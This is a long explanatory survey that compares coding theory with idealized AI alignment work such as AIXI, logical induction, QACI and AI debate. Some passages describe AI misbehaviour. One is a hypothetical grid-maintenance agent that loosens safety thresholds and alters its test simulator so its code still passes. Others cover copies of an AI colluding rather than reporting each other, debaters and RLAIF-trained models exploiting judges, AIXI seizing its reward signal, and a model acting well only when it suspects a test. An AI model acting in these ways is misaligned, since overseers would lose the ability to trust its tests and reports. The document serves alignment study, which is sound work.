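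AIXItl's estimate is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any program within these limits that has a short enough proof. A program that acts very well but cannot justify a high estimate has no influence. Each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. When l = 1,000, the factor 2^l equals the number of codewords in an exhaustive search over 1,000 message bits. The search for proofs takes even longer, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs. Hutter later found a way to avoid the factor 2^l, but it adds a fixed number of steps that is even larger.

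Hutter also considered limiting the length and running time of the environment programs instead. His 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, calls this version practically useless even if the factor 2^l did not matter. In chess, it would be guaranteed to beat only players that search every move by brute force within the time limit t, which play very poorly.

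Veness and colleagues gave up universality to get something that ran. In place of all programs, they used a method from data compression that efficiently averages over a large family of simple predictors, each of which looks at no more than the last 32 to 96 bits of history. In place of every possible future, they sampled a few hundred to 25,000 futures, between two and twelve steps long. The agent started without knowing the rules of any game. This is what it needed for optimal or nearly optimal play in four of them:

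| Game | Steps of experience | Sampled futures per action | Seconds per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Guessing which door hides a tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Poker with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

The agent did at least as well as two competing learning programs on the games used to compare them. It also learned to play a version of Pac-Man in which it could sense only its immediate surroundings and whatever was in its line of sight. Nobody knew the best strategy for that game, so nobody could measure how far the agent fell short of it. Coding theorists could calculate the gap to capacity for any code on a known channel, but AIXI's expected reward is uncomputable.

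Part of the prediction guarantee still holds. If one of the simple predictors describes the environment well, the average over all of them will do almost as well. But there may be no good predictor in the family if the environment depends on something further back than 96 bits. AIXI's automatic exploration largely disappears, because a plan of a few steps often ends before new information becomes useful. The agent therefore has to try random actions, very often at first and then less and less.

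### The choice of programming language

Changing the programming language causes Solomonoff's predictor to make a limited number of extra mistakes, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can ruin AIXI's performance.

In the example with two buttons, suppose the language has a very short program for a world in which pressing the right button once permanently ends all reward. AIXI then keeps pressing the left button. It never gets evidence that this program is wrong, because the program correctly predicts everything that happens while AIXI presses left. A predictor does not have this problem, since it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

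Leike and Hutter proved this in general. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any computable way of behaving and any small number ε, there is a language in which AIXI will behave that way for as long as it can expect an average reward above ε from doing so. An agent rewarded for predicting bits could stick to a rule that is right only one time in three, which is worse than flipping a coin.

It is hard to say what makes such a language too strange for anyone to choose. For ε = 1/1,000, a program in an ordinary language needs only a 10-bit translator to run in the strange one. The translator in the other direction has to describe the behavior that AIXI will be stuck with, so limiting the length of both translators would rule out complicated behaviors but not "always press left". The limit would also require a reference language to measure from, and choosing one raises the same problem.

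The result undermines the earlier proofs that AIXI is optimal. One showed that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every agent, even one that does nothing, because for any agent there are environments that reward exactly what it does. Another proof showed that AIXI gets the highest average reward when each environment counts according to its weight, but this holds only if the weights come from AIXI's own language. If they come from a different language, its average can be close to the lowest possible. A channel's capacity does not depend on a choice like this, since everyone who agrees about the noise calculates the same number.

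The underlying cause is too little exploration, and in 2013 Tor Lattimore described an agent that explores more. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the language. But it has to take exploratory actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous. "Best possible" also means best from the agent's current position, so even an agent stuck in a trap with no way out can meet the standard. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) briefly describes a 2026 design by Ebtekar and Cohen in which a mentor guides the exploration instead.

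### Logical induction

Solomonoff's method handles uncertainty about which program is generating the data. A reasoner with limited time can also be uncertain about what a known program will output. For example, few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although a short calculation would settle it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from any true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A conclusion can never be less probable than a statement that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would already have to be certain whether the digit is a 7.

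Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a standard for reasoners that have not yet worked out all the logical consequences of what they know. They treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. A reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

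Suppose the market always charges 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell one share for each digit, waiting for earlier digits to become known to limit its possible losses. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader gains 30 cents on nine shares out of ten and loses 70 cents on the other, an average profit of 20 cents per share. These profits would grow without limit, so a market that meets the standard must eventually price the shares near 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits.

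If a market paid out only when someone proved a statement, its prices would reflect whether the statement is provable rather than whether it is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's shares in every combination of truth values that basic logic still allows. Statements that nobody can prove or disprove can then keep sensible probabilities, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation still add up to 1.

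Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It goes through all possible trading strategies, adding more each day, and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined trades cannot gain much. They proved that its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, that it often recognizes patterns long before proofs are available, and that it learns to give its future judgments more weight than its present ones.

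Unlike AIXI, this algorithm is computable, but "Logical Induction" calls it "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and it does not choose actions or decide which questions to think about. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether the market meets the standard, so no finite test could show that a faster approximation still meets it. In coding, by contrast, an engineer can measure the failure rate of a code with 1,000-bit blocks.

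### Agents that reason about each other

AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. Ordinary programs have a similar problem. If program A predicts program B by running it, and B predicts A the same way, neither ever finishes.

In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that consistent mutual predictions are possible in principle. Their oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with a probability above p?" The program can use the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

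The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always giving the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

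Game theorists had been trying to solve the grain of truth problem since Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed and named it in 1993. A player who is unsure what the others will do needs to consider a set of strategies that includes the ones equally thoughtful opponents would choose. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to find a large set of this kind. They call the solution "purely theoretical" but note that it allows computable approximations.

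*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended this work. In its strongest result, the players do not know the rules of the game. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, with each hypothesis weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1.

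All of this is limit-computable, but the result does not guarantee a good outcome for the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal satisfies the theorem, even though both players would be better off if neither betrayed the other.

### Agents inside the world they predict

Wyeth and Hutter regard a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated way to put the agent inside its own world. This agent can include itself in its predictions. It is also easier to approximate than AIXI, because one can stop the approximation at any time and use its current answer. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve its own program.

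Wyeth and Hutter also examined a more direct approach, in which a single universal predictor treats the agent's actions as more data to predict. This can fail even in a world where each response just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next response will be a copy. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem for every world without randomness, but whether it does so for random worlds is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also do not know whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause the failure on its own.

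*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. When two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. If one cooperates, the other probably will too, so cooperation looks better than betrayal. With Solomonoff's weights this happens automatically, because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two different ones. The agents' behavior settles into an approximate equilibrium given their beliefs about their similarity, as long as the true world is among their hypotheses. The universal version meets that condition by using a reflective oracle. This is again a result about capability, and the cooperation could be unwelcome to people who rely on one copy of an AI system to report another's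 misbehavior.

Meulemans and colleagues connect this theory to current AI agents, whose underlying models also predict actions and observations together. Language models learn by reducing the sum of −ln pₜ over their training text, where pₜ is the probability they gave to the word or word fragment that came next. Hutter's bound for Solomonoff's predictor comes from a limit on the same sum, although developers did not arrive at language models by approximating AIXI.

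*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* proves guarantees for agents that combine an approximate universal predictor with planning. The guarantees depend on explicit assumptions about how good the approximation is, which situations the data cover and how well the agent plans. Training a model on whole transcripts does not by itself establish that the approximation is good enough, because a model that predicts actions and responses together may still be wrong about what a given action would cause.

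## 2012 to 2026: Alignment proposals that rely on brute-force computation

AIXI pursues whatever reward its designers give it. Other researchers have likewise ignored computing limits to describe what an AI system should pursue. Most of their proposals still can't be run, but one, debate, has become much more practical since 2018.

### The lookup-table argument

In 2024 the online writer Roko argued that aligned AI must be possible in principle, because some lookup table behaves as well as any group of human advisers could. A lookup table has one row for each possible input, with an answer in each row. Suppose every problem and every answer is a string of 1,000 bits. The table then has 2^1000 rows, and a group of advisers with enough time could fill in every one. Their table is one of the 2^(1000 × 2^1000) possible tables, so it exists.

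Critics replied that this shows very little, because the same reasoning proves that a table exists with the most harmful answer in every row, and it offers no way to tell the two tables apart.

Shannon's proof was also nonconstructive, but it was far more useful because it implied that a codebook chosen by coin flips would probably be good. A random lookup table is worthless, because if one in a million possible answers to a problem is acceptable, the table will answer only about one problem in a million acceptably. Coding theorists could also, in principle, test any codebook, but nobody has a comparable test for the table.

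Another version of the argument replaces the table with machines that imitate particular people. It assumes that no detector could tell each imitation from the real person, even with 10³⁵ computing operations, and the superintelligence would be a large organization of these imitations. This is closer to something developers could build, since they can train models to imitate people. But a detector that compares a year of ordinary behavior gives little evidence about how an imitation would act in rare situations, and large organizations of real people often do things that few of their members want.

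### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a way to work out what is good instead of a list of good things. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines this mathematically. The definition starts with a long record of the signals entering and leaving one person's brain. It models the person by combining the predictions of every program that reproduces the record, with more weight on shorter programs, as in Solomonoff's method. It then places this simulated person in a hypothetical environment with an enormous computer and practically unlimited time to think, after which the person outputs a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

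The simulated person has enough computing power to work out what the AI does in the real world and score it accordingly, so the AI can affect the number. The designers don't have to settle any ethical questions themselves, since the simulated person can spend a million years on them. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal to pass a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and the result would not obviously be terrible. He did not consider it an adequate solution.

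No computer could evaluate the definition. The sum over programs is uncomputable for the same reason as in AIXI, and the deliberation would take an absurd amount of computation. The hope is that an AI would not need to do either. People can reason about what such a process would probably conclude, so an equally intelligent AI should be able to as well.

A more worrying problem is that the definition might select the wrong programs. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already pointed out that if the universe follows short laws, the shortest description of a person's behavior may be a description of the whole universe. Such a description would not separate the person from the rest of the universe, and it would be unclear how to move the person into a new environment. He also considered that an agent with far greater resources might be simulating the person.

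Such an agent could capture the definition. Suppose the shortest honest model of the person is 20 bits longer than a program for some other universe, whose inhabitants have decided to produce records like this one. The second program would then have about a million times the weight of the first. Its inhabitants could match the record perfectly, then change the output once it starts to control a powerful AI. Comparing the two programs with the record would not reveal which one is hostile, because both fit all of it. Solomonoff's guarantee only limits the number of wrong predictions, and a single one could be disastrous here. Nobody knows whether hostile programs would be shorter than honest ones, and nobody can check directly because the weights are uncomputable.

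The AI might also influence the deliberation. If the simulated person tries to predict the AI, the AI has a reason to behave in ways that lead the person to choose an easy goal. Designers could require the person to finish deliberating without considering the AI, but then the person could not score the AI's actions.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considered having idealized reflection judge each action instead of judging possible worlds. An AI could then leave questions about how to make decisions to the reflection too. He was unsure whether this would be a satisfactory replacement, but he was not convinced that people had to solve decision theory before building such a system.

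Conitzer raises a doubt that applies even if the mathematics works. A superintelligent AI will probably have options that human concepts fit badly, if at all. Conitzer compares this to ants that were somehow able to align humans with their interests, and imagines several versions of the resulting humans' memoirs, none of which seems completely satisfactory for the ants. Indirect normativity partly addresses this, since the simulated person can develop new concepts during the deliberation. But the more the person changes, the less clear it is that the final judgment reflects what the original person cared about.

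### QACI

About a decade later, Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal proposed a descendant of this idea called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson state it mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. A person receives a long, distinctive file that serves as the question and has a fixed interval, say one day, to save an answer in a second file. The designers then write both files into the AI's goal.

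The definition covers every computable universe, again with more weight on simpler ones, and locates the two files in them. It then defines the answer to a new question as what the answer file would have contained if the question file had held that question instead. Nobody has to ask the new question in reality. An answer can include another question for the same person on the same hypothetical day, so a chain of one-day intervals can add up to deliberation of any length. The final answer is a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and the AI tries to get the highest score.

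According to *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, the goal refers to files because data that a person has influenced is an easier target than something like diamonds. To make an AI maximize the number of diamonds, designers would need a definition of a diamond that stays correct even if their physics is wrong. The disadvantage of using the data is that the person gets all the power. If that person really wanted as many diamonds as possible, QACI would produce them.

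People who hear about QACI often object that it is uncomputable. *The formal goal is a pointer* answers that the goal only has to identify someone's values unambiguously, and that a sufficiently capable AI will figure them out as part of its general understanding of the world. This answer has some merit, since logical induction can give sensible probabilities to facts that nobody has calculated yet. But QACI's designers could not check the AI's guess against the true answer, even for a small case.

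The reply also assumes that the AI is trying to satisfy the formal goal. Nobody yet knows how to build a capable system that does this instead of pursuing a different goal it learned in training. The person in the interval may also be unable to do the job. One critic said that in the same position they would have to become much smarter before they could start.

According to the discussion in *All we need is a pointer*, it also seems unsafe to assume that an AI will handle unsolved philosophical questions correctly by default. One participant was 60 percent confident that almost everyone, including Mao Zedong, would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. If that is wrong, the choice of person matters a great deal.

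### Kosoy's infra-Bayesian proposals

In Vanessa Kosoy's proposals, an AI infers what a person wants from what the person does, without simulating a long deliberation. The proposals use infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020 for agents in worlds too complicated for them to describe completely. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its probability over full descriptions of the world, and its guarantees can fail if none of them is true. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify that every even-numbered bit comes from a fair coin and leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. The agent then chooses the behavior with the best expected result in the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

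In a proposal from 2022, the AI starts with its own source code and a set of hypotheses about the physical world. It works out which computations the world is running and looks among them for agents whose choices determined whether the AI would exist. Its user should be one of these. The AI then compares possible utility functions for the user. Roughly, the score of a utility function U is

2^(−K(U)) / P(U),

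where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U, and P(U) is the probability that randomly chosen behavior would satisfy U at least as well as the user's own behavior does.

Suppose one candidate takes 8 bits to describe, and random behavior would satisfy it as well as the user does one time in a thousand. Its score is 1,000/2⁸, or about 3.9. A second candidate fits the user's behavior better, so random behavior would do as well only one time in a million, but it takes 25 bits to describe. Its score is 1,000,000/2²⁵, or about 0.03. The AI considers the first about 130 times as likely. The formula favors goals that the user pursues effectively, but not goals that merely list everything the user did. The AI then chooses its own behavior to satisfy the inferred utility function.

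K(U) is uncomputable, and calculating P(U) by brute force would mean going through every way the user could have behaved. The scoring rule also treats people as competent at getting what they want. Someone who keeps failing to quit smoking could look like someone whose goal is to smoke, so the method may need a detailed theory of human mistakes.

Hostile hypotheses are a danger here too, because agents that simulate the AI might also count as having caused it to exist. The proposal relies on a separate step to distinguish these agents from the user. The original version of the underlying theory also did not allow an agent to prefer that a computation not run, so an agent could be indifferent to a simulated mind in pain but could never consider running that simulation worse than not running it.

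### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to debate each other. Two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge awards the win to the one that gave the most true and useful information.

Complexity theory suggests how much this could help. The analysis assumes that the judge can do only a polynomial amount of work, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. A judge who reads a single argument can settle questions in NP, the class for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. With two debaters who play optimally, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

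A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 100 moves. The judge could never examine every line of play. But if one debater chooses White's moves and the other Black's, the judge only has to follow one game and see who wins. If White has a forced win, the debater playing White can win whatever the other does. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two-player games in general as debates about who wins.

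Like Shannon's theorem, this result assumes a participant that nobody can build. The judge has little to compute, but the debaters may need exponential time to find the best move.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had to identify a digit from a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

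### Limiting the honest debater's work

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the requirement that the honest debater have unlimited computing power. They consider an AI carrying out a long task that depends on human judgment at many steps, such as drafting a contract. They treat human judgment as a black box that anyone can consult but nobody can write as a program. The best-known methods for checking a single powerful system don't work in general when a calculation uses a black box, so they kept a second debater.

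In the simplest protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of the task. The other, Bob, points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For a task with T steps, an honest debater does on the order of T log T steps of work, or about 20 million for a million-step task. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however long the task. An honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

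Real people don't always give the same answer, so another version treats human judgments as random. Suppose the task is to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice estimates that 75 percent of raters would call one study flawed. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75 percent.

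This works well only if small errors do not add up. In a task with 1,000 judgments, an error of 0.1 percentage points in each could in the worst case completely change the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no judgment's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K × δ. The number of human judgments needed grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million human judgments to settle one objection. The computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, but the theorem clearly does not give a practical number of judgments.

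The method also requires a complete argument that people could check in full given enough time. The debaters have to predict human judgment very accurately, and the protocol does not protect against mistakes people make consistently.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a debate the judge must read. It considers a calculation made of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. If there are a million operations, the judge reads about 20 bits to see which one Bob named, and 3 more to see Alice's values for that operation and its two inputs. When the answer depends on a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits, so 23 is close to the minimum.

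Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that even for the hardest problems that debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But they again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and reading a bit may be much easier than making the judgment it stands for.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so it would be better for Alice to divide a claim into a few smaller ones and for Bob to choose which one to examine further. But experiments with human debaters in 2020 showed that a dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

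Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no one knows a fast method for finding its factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can only guess which one, and if Alice keeps dividing the chosen range into ten, his chance of guessing right five times in a row is one in 100,000.

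*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob does not have to find the mistake. He gives probabilities for Alice's claims, and Alice has to choose one and bet that his probability is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that each has a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she averages zero. No other bet does better unless she can find the factor. At each level, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with his probabilities for its parts, and at the last level it compares his probability with a human judgment.

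The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can express a little doubt about each of her claims. She therefore needs a stable argument, whose conclusion does not depend too much on any few claims. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the chance of this is at most 4ε, so the stability parameter ρ is 4. In a proof with twelve steps that must all be right, the chance of failure can be as high as 12ε, so ρ is 12. With five levels of claims, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ⁵, which is 1,024 for the studies and 248,832 for the proof.

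Stability is necessary only for honest arguments to succeed. Bob can still defeat an unstable false argument on average, so the protocol errs toward rejecting claims. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check those and using debate for less precise evidence. Their original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which they corrected in a July 2026 revision.

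Bob also does much less work than a direct search would require, but the amount can still be enormous. If Alice makes q claims at each level, the bound on the size of Bob's strategy includes the factor q × 2^(3q). For twelve claims, that factor is about 800 billion. Forney's concatenated codes had a similar weakness at rates close to capacity.

The proof's construction of Bob's strategy is also impractical. It corrects his probabilities wherever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, and each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. The hope is that ordinary training will find a good strategy.

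### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems with equal abilities, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. They ask when a single untrusted system could convince a judge instead. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible for some calculations that use a black box. If one wrong answer from the box can change the result, the judge has to check every answer.

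It becomes possible if a small share of wrong answers doesn't change the result. Suppose a calculation uses a million human judgments and its result stays the same unless more than 1 percent of them are wrong. To change the result, a dishonest system would have to falsify more than 10,000 judgments, and 460 random checks would catch at least one with a probability of about 99 percent. The judge also has to verify that the system asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues solved that problem too. They also gave a method in which the judge consults the black box only once, but it requires the box to behave like a low-degree polynomial, the same kind of structure that Reed-Solomon codes use. Human judgment is unlikely to be this regular, so the first method seems more relevant to alignment.

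### Experiments with debate

The theorems describe ideal debaters and mostly reliable judges, so experiments are needed to find out what happens with people and language models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews the early results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debaters who could see a text hidden from the judge helped the judge more than a single adviser did.

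Later experiments used debate for training. In a 2024 experiment, models trained by debating themselves made judges more accurate. In 2026, training with a weaker language model as judge improved answers to mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Two other experiments are more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports the idea that a debate can help a weaker judge decide which answers to reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training on AI feedback, in which one model learns from another model's ratings. Models trained this way can learn to get high ratings without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. Debate training reduced reward hacking, even though the judge was a weaker model that did not learn during the experiment.

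Developers would like to use AI judges because people are slow and expensive. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports an experiment in which debate helped people correct their mistakes but did not help weaker models correct theirs, so success with one kind of judge is weak evidence about the other. The paper also tested panels of judges. Other researchers had shown that a dishonest debater can win if a judge makes systematic errors, and that a varied panel might reduce this risk. A panel can help only if its members make different mistakes, since a majority vote cannot correct an error that most of them share.

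## Which conditions of coding theory's success alignment research shares

Many idealized proposals come from researchers who think people should learn to solve alignment with unlimited computing power before trying to solve it on real computers. Coding theory developed in that order and succeeded. But coding theorists had other advantages, including cheap tests and failures that did little harm.

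### The case for starting with unlimited computing power

*Unbounded analysis*, an online explainer, argues that anyone who can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of this research, gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible.

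Researchers know how to write a program that would get high scores from an indestructible box. Like AIXI, it would consider every hypothesis about the box up to some length and choose the actions with the best scores predicted by the surviving hypotheses. It could ignore everything in a hypothesis except the predicted score. A program meant to produce diamonds would receive no score, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and find them again after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI's point was that nobody could write the diamond program, even for an arbitrarily large computer.

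The explainer gives other reasons. Objections to a precise proposal are harder to dodge. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize its reward signal, nobody could reply that the proposal meant something else. Some problems are also hard to reproduce in simple programs that run today. One is how an agent could trust a successor it had designed, which researchers studied only on paper for roughly nine years.

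That problem also shows how the method can go wrong, because assuming unlimited computing power removes the hard part. An agent could then simulate its successor exactly and check everything it would do. But the agent would have to be larger than the successor, which rules out most of the improvements that make a successor worth building.

Researchers can also hide the hard part in an undefined term. AIXI's formula does not properly account for actions that damage the agent itself, such as dropping an anvil on its own head. Adding a term for the expected value of all such effects would only name the problem unless there were a way to calculate it. According to the explainer, a warning sign of both mistakes is that the paper was very easy to write. The explainer also concedes that errors are more likely to survive when nobody can run the code.

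Assuming unlimited computing power can hide problems that arise only when computing is limited. The original analysis of debate assumed that debaters could find any flaw, so it did not reveal the problem of arguments whose flaws neither side can find. Similarly, Shannon's theorem does not show that one code can outperform another under optimal decoding but do worse with message passing.

### Critics and replies

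In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to assess five of MIRI's recent papers and results. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because so few people were qualified to judge the research. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, which makes the advisers' objection stronger now.

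In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered reviewers on behalf of MIRI. One reviewer expected practical AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, so problems with ideal logical reasoners might never affect them. Soares replied that rules of thumb probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. Another reviewer objected that an algorithm took exponential time. Soares replied that existing ideals of reasoning were uncomputable, so even a "doubly exponential" algorithm was progress.

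A third objection was that perfect reasoning in the long run is different from safety. A system with excellent long-run guarantees can still be badly overconfident at any given moment, and a system that misses some patterns can be safe if it knows how uncertain it is. Soares agreed that pursuing perfection can get in the way of good solutions, and said the aim was to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning.

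A similar argument began when Altair (2025) wrote in *Agent foundations* that it was hard even to think of how experiments would be relevant to this kind of work. An anonymous critic replied that researchers could test their theories on people and on current AI models. The critic also warned against being impressed by famous cases of abstract mathematics that became useful, because nobody hears about the far more numerous ones that did not. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed information theory among the important ideas that came from reasoning rather than experiment. The critic responded that such ideas succeeded only because scientists then tested and corrected them.

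Shannon found the limit by reasoning alone, but Berrou and his colleagues chose much of the design of turbo codes by trial and error. This suggests that experiments matter most when researchers are choosing among approximations.

MIRI (2024) reports that it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned toward public awareness and governance in 2023. It had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. That judgment concerns speed and does not show that the theory was wrong. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee defended the earlier work as a "slam dunk at the time", arguing that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

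### Measuring success

Coding theorists agreed on their goal, which was a low error probability at a given rate and signal power. Alignment research lacks an agreed measure of this kind. *My research agenda in agent foundations* notes that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and adds that researchers do not even understand its basic objects of study.

Alignment research has no measure comparable to an error rate, which makes its disputes hard to settle. Many experts doubted the first turbo codes, but within a year several laboratories had confirmed the results by counting errors. Open Philanthropy had twelve reviewers, and one of its staff spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, but the organization remained uncertain about its conclusion.

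*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes one possible measure of success, the share of the information in a concept such as "harm" that an AI's specification captures. To calculate it, researchers would first need to know how much uncertainty the concept contains, which Young suggests estimating from how often people disagree about ethical cases. Researchers can already measure success on narrower tasks, such as how often a debate leads a judge to the right answer, but only on questions they can answer themselves.

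### A realistic model and noise that does not adapt

In coding, the Gaussian model fit deep-space links closely enough for engineers to rely on its predictions. Alignment researchers have realistic models only for limited settings, such as board games. MIRI describes a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell that shows how much a model can miss. They used a search program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. One of the resulting circuits used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors that a human designer would have needed. If the researchers had tested the design only in a simulation without radio waves, they would not have discovered that it depended on the computer.

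*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* explains why omitting side channels from a model becomes more dangerous as optimization gets stronger. A strong optimizer would use any side channels available, so a model without them may leave out the problem researchers are worried about.

For capable systems, alignment also lacks noise that is independent of the method used to counter it. In coding theory, an opponent who knows the code can target the positions where two codewords differ, so a typical parity code of rate 1/2 tolerates only about half as many hostile flips as random ones.

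In alignment, the closest counterpart to noise is a flaw in the objective or in human oversight, and an optimizer may seek out such flaws. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its reward depends on few outages and on passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that cause them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The agent's errors are concentrated where the objective protects people least.

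### Tests and the cost of failure

Alignment researchers can easily run tests, but the results are much harder to interpret than those of a coding simulation. If 3 million simulated blocks all decode correctly, an engineer can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. This inference works because the simulated noise follows the same rule as the noise on the channel.

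Researchers can also give an AI model 3 million test requests, but real requests may differ. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ways a model could do well on its training objective and still act unsafely elsewhere. The inputs might change, an adversary might supply the worst possible prompt, the reward might be wrong, human oversight might fail, or training might have produced a hidden optimizer with its own aim. A system with such an aim might behave well whenever it suspects a test, in which case even a billion successful tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

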